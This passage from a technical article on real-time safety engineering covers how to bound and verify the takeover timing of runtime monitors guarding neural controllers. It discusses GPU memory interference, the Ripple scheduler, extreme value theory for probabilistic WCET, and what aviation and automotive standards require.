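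These slowdowns are averages over long runs, so they can understate the delay to a short monitor. An allowance of 53 MB per second permits about 830 accesses per millisecond, and a program may use them all at once. On the simulated chip, that burst could occupy one bank for about 39 microseconds. A task that runs for a millisecond would lose only about 4% of its time, but a monitor that normally takes 1 microsecond could take many times longer. For a short monitor, engineers should add the duration of the longest possible burst to the bound instead of increasing the bound by 10%.

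Limits based on processor counters also miss the GPU's traffic. Some processors have hardware limiters for memory traffic, such as Intel's RDT and Arm's MPAM. *Per-Bank Bandwidth Regulation of Shared Last-Level Cache for Real-Time Systems* (2024) describes another design, MemPol, which uses a dedicated microcontroller to measure and limit memory traffic. The DGX Spark provides no counters for its shared memory traffic, and its firmware does not enable MPAM.

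Slowing the GPU down is a poor substitute. When Zhang and Ma reduced its clock from 2.4 to 1.1 GHz, the processor tasks' typical time fell by only 7%, while text generation took about twice as long. Restricting the language model to 8 of the GPU's 48 processing units also helped little.

### Pausing inference while the monitor runs

If the GPU is idle while the monitor runs, the two cannot compete for memory. But most inference software can pause only between complete passes through the network. On the DGX Spark, one pass of an 8-billion-parameter language model takes 69 to 74 milliseconds, which is longer than the braking car's takeover deadline.

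Zhang and Ma's system, Ripple, can pause after individual layers, which took 1.7 to 8.4 milliseconds each in their tests. It uses the amount of data each layer reads, along with measurements from past runs, to estimate how much that traffic delays each processor task. Before it starts more GPU work, it checks how much extra delay the active tasks can tolerate.

The table compares Ripple with unrestricted inference and with SiGAMMA, an earlier method that blocks the GPU whenever a protected task runs. It gives the highest share of missed deadlines among the processor tasks and the language model's speed. Each deadline is a multiple of the task's 99th-percentile time, measured while the models were loaded but idle.

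| Deadline | Unrestricted | SiGAMMA | Ripple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | 100% missed, 9.55 tokens/s | 99.98% missed, 6.16 tokens/s | 0.82% missed, 4.06 tokens/s |
| 1.5× | 99.72% missed, 9.55 tokens/s | 21.50% missed, 6.16 tokens/s | 0.78% missed, 7.00 tokens/s |
| 2.0× | 17.27% missed, 9.55 tokens/s | 0.02% missed, 6.16 tokens/s | 0.08% missed, 8.44 tokens/s |

Ripple met its target of at most 2% missed deadlines in every setting of the main comparison, and in every 100-second window of a one-hour test. This target suits tasks such as updating a map of nearby obstacles, but it is far too lenient for a safety monitor. A monitor that runs 50 times a second could miss one deadline every second and still meet it. In another test, a three-second GPU copy raised the miss rates to between 3.2% and 3.7%. Ripple's scheduler also occupies one of the processor's faster cores.

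A fixed schedule can protect the monitor more firmly, because engineers know in advance when it will run. Suppose the monitor needs 1 millisecond in every 20. If no layer takes longer than 8.4 milliseconds, the scheduler must not start a new layer in the 8.4 milliseconds before each monitor run, so the GPU can start new work during only 10.6 of every 20 milliseconds. Splitting the work into smaller units would waste less time. The guarantee also needs a proved limit on how long the longest unit can take, and 8.4 milliseconds is only an observed maximum.

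### What aviation guidance asks for

*AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022), from Europe's aviation safety agency (EASA), explains how a manufacturer can show that a multicore processor is acceptable in an aircraft. It applies when software or hardware on the chip has one of the three most demanding of five assurance levels. The US version, the FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024), is also active. Neither document is mandatory, but a manufacturer that uses another method under the European guidance must show that the method is equally safe.

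The guidance defines an *interference channel* as any feature through which one program can affect another. For the two highest assurance levels, manufacturers must find the channels that could affect their software and verify that their countermeasures work. They must also allocate the shared resources and show that the chip can meet the worst-case combined demand. They must document features that change the chip's behaviour during operation, such as automatic clock changes.

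The rules for WCET depend on how well the chip separates its programs. Under *robust partitioning*, no program can use more than its share of resources or execution time, whatever runs on the other cores. Manufacturers who have verified this may determine each program's WCET separately. Without that verification, they may do so only for programs they have shown to be protected from timing interference. For other programs, they must determine the WCET by analysis and confirm it by tests on the real processor with all the final software running.

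Robust partitioning therefore lets engineers replace the neural network without confirming the monitor's timing again, provided the partitioning has been verified and the new software stays within the same limits. Without it, they have to confirm the timing each time they change the network or inference library, because either change alters the final software.

The guidance is less clear about GPUs. It exempts cores that are connected only by ordinary aircraft data buses and share no memory, cache or interconnect, and it includes graphics processors controlled by another core in this category. A GPU like the DGX Spark's is controlled by another core but shares memory with the processor. Given the measured slowdowns, engineers should treat such a GPU as an interference channel.

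EASA also suggests a *safety net* outside the multicore processor to detect and handle failures inside it. For a neural controller, this could be a separate microcontroller that runs the monitor and the fallback controller.

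## Checking the bound by measurement and judging a timing claim

Many chips that run neural controllers have no published timing model for static analysis, so engineers have to measure the finished machine. Even with a model, they need measurements to check that it matches the real chip.

Because tests can refute a bound but never prove one, engineers often add a margin, such as 20%, to the longest time measured. Davis and Cucu-Grosjean (2019), in *A Survey of Probabilistic Timing Analysis Techniques for Real-Time Systems*, say that this margin comes from industrial practice and does not guarantee an upper bound. Such a margin would not have covered the 60-second run of the spacecraft filter, whose median run time was 8.4 milliseconds.

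### Searching for slow runs

The choice of tests can matter more than their number. In *Conditional Work Bounds and Timing Evidence for an Industrial NDT Scan Matcher*, Takano (2026) timed a program from Autoware, an open-source system for self-driving vehicles. The program locates the vehicle by matching laser scans to a map. Like many safety filters, it repeats a calculation until the answer is good enough. It is limited to 30 repetitions, and a new scan arrives every 100 milliseconds.

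Takano looked for slow inputs by counting steps, because measured times are noisy and differ between machines. A rewritten version of the program counted the steps it ran, while a search changed the inputs to raise the counts. One input reached 3,968,000 evaluations, the highest count the limits allow (2,000 laser points × 64 map cells per point × 31 passes).

On this input, the original program took up to 988 milliseconds. In a recorded drive through Istanbul, its slowest run took 133 milliseconds. Part of the gap comes from settings that Autoware does not normally use, but a search restricted to the normal settings still found an input that took 193 milliseconds. Takano does not present any of these times as a bound. The step counts are also an imperfect guide to running time, since the input with the most evaluations was not the slowest for the rewritten version.

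Repeated tests tend to leave the program's data in the cache, which shortens the measured times. Engineers can empty the cache before each run, or fill it with another program's changed data, which the processor must write back to memory before reusing the space. Clearing the cache raised Takano's median times by at most 3.1%, because refilling it takes little time compared with such a long computation. Cache misses have a larger relative effect on short monitors. The constraint monitor analysed earlier needs at most 570 cycles with its code in the cache, but 1,611 if it misses three times at 347 cycles each.

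The test also needs to run the real network under its heaviest load, with the longest output it may produce. Takano's competing programs raised the longest times by at most 7.3%, while a language model slowed tasks on the DGX Spark by up to 2.5 times. Isolating a program from other work does not necessarily make it faster. The original program's longest times were 1% to 23% shorter under ordinary Linux scheduling than on a reserved processor core, and Takano could not identify a single cause.

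To keep heat from distorting the results, Takano fixed the clock speed and repeated any series in which the processor's speed shifted by more than 10%. This makes sense when comparing two programs, but a safety test has to keep the slow runs. Engineers should heat the machine by running it at full load in the highest permitted air temperature, and include every run in the results.

Recording times can slow the program down too. Reading a clock takes little time, but writing a log entry may make the program wait for storage. Takano therefore never timed the versions that recorded step counts. If the tracing code stays in the finished product, the bound should include the time it takes. Otherwise, engineers should repeat the tests without it.

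### Timing the whole takeover

Timing the monitor's code leaves out the sensors, the messages between programs and the actuators. To include them, engineers inject a fault into the running machine and measure the time until the motor's torque or the brake pressure changes. A separate instrument should record both the injection and the change, because the fault may stop the computer's own clock.

Different faults test different parts of the takeover. A dangerous command tests the monitor, a network that never finishes tests the timer, and an operating-system crash tests whether the fallback controller can run without that system. The tests should also include a sensor that keeps sending the same reading.

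The moment of injection also matters. The braking car's sensor takes a reading every 20 milliseconds, so the worst moment to inject is just after a reading. An injection at a random time has a 1 in 20 chance of falling in the worst millisecond, and engineers would need 59 injections for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. Stepping the injection time through the period is more efficient. If several tasks run on separate clocks, the tests have to cover the combinations of their timings.

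### A monitor on a delivery robot

Jäger and colleagues tested their monitor on a wheeled robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. Every 50 milliseconds, the monitor predicts where the current command will take the robot and checks whether a fallback controller could recover from there. Over 81,749 decisions, the monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.040 milliseconds and a maximum of 4.13 milliseconds. They consider this overhead negligible but call for a formal timing and schedulability analysis to investigate the gap between the average and the maximum.

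The robot drove in circles during these measurements. A neural network drove it only in later runs on an urban track, so the peak time does not show how much inference slows the monitor. The circles may also have been an easy test, because the monitor combines stored safe regions for every path curvature the robot may soon meet, and a winding path could require more regions.

The team also had to increase how far ahead the monitor predicts. The table gives the robot's largest distance from its path when the team injected faults:

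| Test | 1 step (50 ms) | 10 steps (0.5 s) | 15 steps (0.75 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal simulation | 0.98 m | not tested | not tested |
| Simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise | 3.28 m | 0.89 m | 0.47 m |
| Real robot on circular paths | 11.44 m | 1.11 m | 0.68 m |

A one-step prediction was enough when the simulated robot moved exactly as the monitor's model assumed. On the real robot, there were still three violations with a ten-step prediction, all in runs where the monitor could choose between two fallback controllers. Only 15 steps kept the robot safe in every configuration. For the urban runs with the neural network, the team used 12 steps, and the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path in all three runs.

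The longer prediction makes up for effects missing from the model, such as wheel slip and slow actuators. It covers 0.75 seconds, about 180 times the monitor's longest measured computing time. Checking only the computing time would not have revealed the problem with the one-step version, which let the robot stray more than 11 metres. The 15-step setting was found by experiment, so another surface or a heavier load might need more steps. Jäger and colleagues suggest including wheel slip and actuator delay in the offline proof instead.

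### What 81,749 decisions support

At one decision every 50 milliseconds, the data cover about 68 minutes. Suppose for now that the decisions are independent and all come from the same distribution. Consider the slowest fraction $p$ of all possible decisions. The chance that $n$ decisions include none of them is

$$(1-p)^n$$

This falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. With 95% confidence, the chance that a decision exceeds the observed peak is therefore at most 3 in 81,749. The monitor makes 72,000 decisions an hour, so it could exceed 4.13 milliseconds up to 2.6 times an hour.

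Under the same assumptions, a second test of equal length would have a 50% chance of exceeding the longest response time measured in the first. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor exceeds a given response time less than once in 1,000 hours, engineers would need to test it for 3,000 hours without the monitor exceeding that time.

Independence is doubtful because consecutive decisions use similar inputs and run with similar data in the cache. A background program or a hot processor can also slow many decisions in a row. If slow decisions come in one-second bursts, the limit of 2.6 an hour applies to the bursts, and each could contain 20 slow decisions. The assumption that all decisions come from the same distribution is weaker still, since the monitor's timing may change once a network is running beside it.

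Exceeding 4.13 milliseconds also does not mean missing the 50-millisecond period. A 5-millisecond decision would set a new record but probably do no harm. A run would have to last 12 times as long as the peak to miss the period. Such runs may be extremely rare, but the count alone is not enough to establish this. No decision took longer than 50 milliseconds, so the same calculation gives the same limit of 2.6 missed periods an hour. Lowering that limit requires either more data or an assumption about how quickly long runs become rarer.

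### Estimating times beyond the longest run

*Extreme value theory*, a branch of statistics also used to estimate rare floods, provides such an assumption. Engineers use it to estimate a *probabilistic WCET*, a curve that shows, for each possible time, the chance that a run will take longer. The name is misleading because the WCET is a single number. Davis and Cucu-Grosjean define the curve as an upper limit on these chances that holds for every valid pattern of operation.

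A common method works as follows:

1. Run the program many times with planned inputs and hardware states.
2. Check that the times are independent, or at least that their statistical pattern does not change over time.
3. Choose a high threshold $u$ and keep only the runs that exceed it.
4. Fit a curve to the amounts $y$ by which they exceed it.
5. Check the fit, then extend the curve to the desired probability.

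The curve in step 4 is the generalised Pareto distribution:

$$P(X > u + y \mid X > u) = \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

Here $X$ is the execution time and $\sigma$ sets the scale. The shape $\xi$ determines how quickly long runs become rarer. The curve has a maximum time if $\xi$ is negative, but extremely long runs remain possible if $\xi$ is positive. Another method divides the runs into blocks and fits a related curve to the longest time in each block.

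Suppose 1% of a monitor's runs take longer than 1 millisecond, and $\sigma$ is 0.2 milliseconds. The time that one run in a billion exceeds is then:

| Shape $\xi$ | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 2.6 ms |
| 0 (the exponential curve) | 4.2 ms |
| 0.1 | 9.0 ms |
| 0.3 | 84 ms |

A test of 10,000 runs leaves only 100 above the threshold, so the standard error of $\xi$ is about 0.1. If the fitted value is 0.1, the data are compatible with every row of the table.

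*Physics-Bounded mmWave Sensing for Schedulable, Privacy-Preserving Human Pose Estimation* (2026) applied the theory to a radar system that tracks human posture, using 10,000 frames for each setting. The fitted shape parameters were between −0.12 and −0.08. The times for one run in a million were 0.4 to 1.3 milliseconds above a simpler limit, the 99.9th percentile plus 5%. The paper describes its timing limit as a probabilistic bound and does not claim to prove that longer runs are impossible.

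### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that tests may not represent future operation. If the monitor rarely takes the path to the fallback controller during testing, the curve mostly describes the normal path. No statistical check on the recorded times can reveal this, and Davis and Cucu-Grosjean call it a key open problem. Supporters reply that engineers can analyse each path separately and use the highest curve. Engineers can also make the hardware's timing more uniform, for example by forcing variable-length operations to always take their maximum time.

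Some researchers use caches that place data at random, so that tests sample many different layouts. But a rare layout can make several important items compete for the same place. If such a layout occurs once in a million runs, it takes about 20 million runs to reduce the chance of missing it to one in a billion. Davis and Cucu-Grosjean question the results of 12 earlier papers because those papers apparently did not check for such layouts.

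Another objection is that successive runs influence each other. Early applications of the theory required independent runs. Later mathematics also covers dependent runs whose pattern is stable and whose extreme values do not cluster, but engineers still have to check these conditions. Takano found correlations of up to 0.74 between nearby runs, where independent runs would have given about 0.03. One of 18 fitted curves also failed a check against the data, so Takano published only the observed maxima.

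Dependence also matters when engineers add up several runs to calculate a response time. In *What Really is pWCET?*, Bozhko, Marković and colleagues (2023) describe a program whose runs take about 10, 20, 30 and 40 time units in turn, each varying by up to 2. A less urgent task needs 110 units and has a deadline of 200. The program runs four times before that deadline and uses at least 92 units, so the task always misses it. If engineers treat the four runs as independent draws from the probabilistic WCET curve, they calculate a roughly 25% chance that the task finishes in time. The paper proposes a stricter definition of pWCET and gives a computer-checked proof that it makes such calculations safe.

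The choice of curve and threshold adds further uncertainty. *Worst-Case Convergence Time of ML Algorithms via Extreme Value Theory* (2024) warns that allowing only one of the theory's three families of curves can produce unsafe estimates. Toba, Yano and Azumi (2025), in *Generalized Inequality-based Approach for Probabilistic WCET Estimation*, avoid both choices by using inequalities that hold for any distribution. A basic version is

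$$P(X \ge b) \le \frac{E(X^k)}{b^k}$$

where $E(X^k)$ is the average of the execution time raised to the power $k$. For the delivery robot, the published mean and standard deviation give $E(X^2) \approx 0.0024$. With $b = 50$ milliseconds, the chance of a miss is at most about one in a million per decision, or one miss every 15 hours. This is a much lower rate than 2.6 an hour, but it assumes that the measured averages are correct. A single 50-millisecond run among the 81,749 would have made $E(X^2)$ about 14 times larger.

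This inequality can also be very pessimistic. For one Autoware program with occasional very long runs, the best version estimated that one run in a thousand would exceed a time about twice as long as the longest run observed. Toba and colleagues obtain tighter limits by replacing $X^k$ with functions that level off, so rare long runs have less influence on the average.

Supporters of probabilistic methods also criticize the alternatives. Cucu-Grosjean, in *Statistical, Stochastic or Probabilistic (Worst-Case Execution) Execution Time?*, argues that considering only worst cases often makes timing analysis very pessimistic. Some evidence supports extrapolation. According to Davis and Cucu-Grosjean, a 2009 study of more than 100 tasks on a commercial processor checked its estimates against further measurements, over two million for one task. The estimates predicted extreme execution times much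 better than the observed maximum did, but some tasks still had long execution times more often than predicted.

For a safety monitor, extrapolation is better evidence than an arbitrary 20% margin, provided the tests include takeovers under full inference load. Extrapolation alone is still too weak to support a one-in-a-billion claim.

### Static, measured and hybrid results

*Hybrid analysis* measures the execution times of short pieces of a program, then uses the program's control-flow graph to find the slowest path through them. It can cover paths that no test ran from start to finish, and it needs no model of the processor.

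For the constraint monitor, static analysis gave a bound of 660 cycles. If at most three of its eight checks ever took the slower branch in testing, the longest measured run would be 535 cycles, even with an empty cache. A hybrid method would assume that all eight checks take the slower branch. If engineers timed each piece with its code already in the cache, the method would give 570 cycles, which is too low. If one slow check missed the cache three times during the measurements, the method might count those misses for all eight checks and give 1,290 cycles.

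| Method | What it needs | How the result can be too low |
|---|---|---|
| Longest measured run | The finished machine and well-chosen tests | The slowest run never occurs in testing |
| Extreme value theory | Many runs that pass the statistical checks | The tests differ from operation, or the curve is wrong |
| Hybrid analysis | Times for every piece of code, and the control-flow graph | A piece runs slower after a path that nobody tested |
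| Static analysis | A correct processor model and limits on all loops | The model or a loop limit is wrong |

If there is a trustworthy timing model of the processor, static analysis gives the strongest evidence for a short monitor, and measurements then test the bound. Without such a model, running the monitor on a simpler chip often helps more than using more elaborate statistics.

### What the standards ask about timing

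The 2021 edition of ASTM F3269, a standard practice for runtime assurance on aircraft, covers systems in which a monitor passes control from a complex function to a recovery function. The recovery function has to take over early enough to keep the aircraft within its safety limits, so developers need to account for the whole delay. The standard does not prescribe a method for calculating WCET.

DO-178C, published in 2011, covers software in civil aircraft. For the three most demanding of its five levels, developers must check worst-case execution timing when they review the source code. They must also assess how the compiler, linker and hardware affect that timing. Developers run tests on the target computer to find failures to meet timing requirements, and they report the timing margins and how they measured them in the final summary for the certification authority.

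The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 requires an upper estimate of execution time for road vehicle software. It also lists blocked execution, deadlocks and wrongly allocated processor time among the ways one piece of software can disturb another. The fault-tolerant time interval limits the total time for detecting a fault and reacting to it.

A small probability from extreme value theory is not sufficient by itself under any of the three standards. They require developers to justify their timing figures and the assumptions behind them. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, found 423 assumptions behind 321 guarantees in 104 papers on controlled machines. A guarantee proved for a model applies to the real machine only if its assumptions hold there. The table below lists what a reviewer can check for each part of a takeover claim and the most relevant standards.

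| Part of the claim | Evidence that supports it | Sign that it is missing | Standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover deadline | A calculation for the worst command, with stated limits on speed, load and road surface | The deadline is simply the control period or the time to collision | F3269, ISO 26262 |
| Bounded work | A proved limit on every loop, and a safe response if a solver reaches it | Only average iteration counts | DO-178C, ISO 26262 |
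| Execution time | A WCET bound for the exact program and chip, checked by tests with deliberately slow inputs | A "worst case" that is only the longest measured run | DO-178C, ISO 26262 |
| Response time | A scheduling analysis that includes interrupts and more urgent tasks | A comparison of execution time alone with the deadline | DO-178C, ISO 26262 |
| Isolation from the network | Limits on shared resources, tested under the heaviest inference and memory load | Monitor timings taken while the network was idle | DO-178C with the multicore guidance, ISO 26262 |
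| Complete reaction time | Injected faults, timed from hazard to actuation at different points in the period | Timings that begin and end inside the software | F3269, ISO 26262 |
| Probability of a late takeover, if claimed | Tests for dependence, and reasons why the test conditions match operation | A one-in-a-billion figure from a few thousand runs | No specific method in any of the three |
| Validity after changes | New analysis and tests after a change to the compiler, network, libraries or hardware | Results from an earlier version | DO-178C, ISO 26262 |
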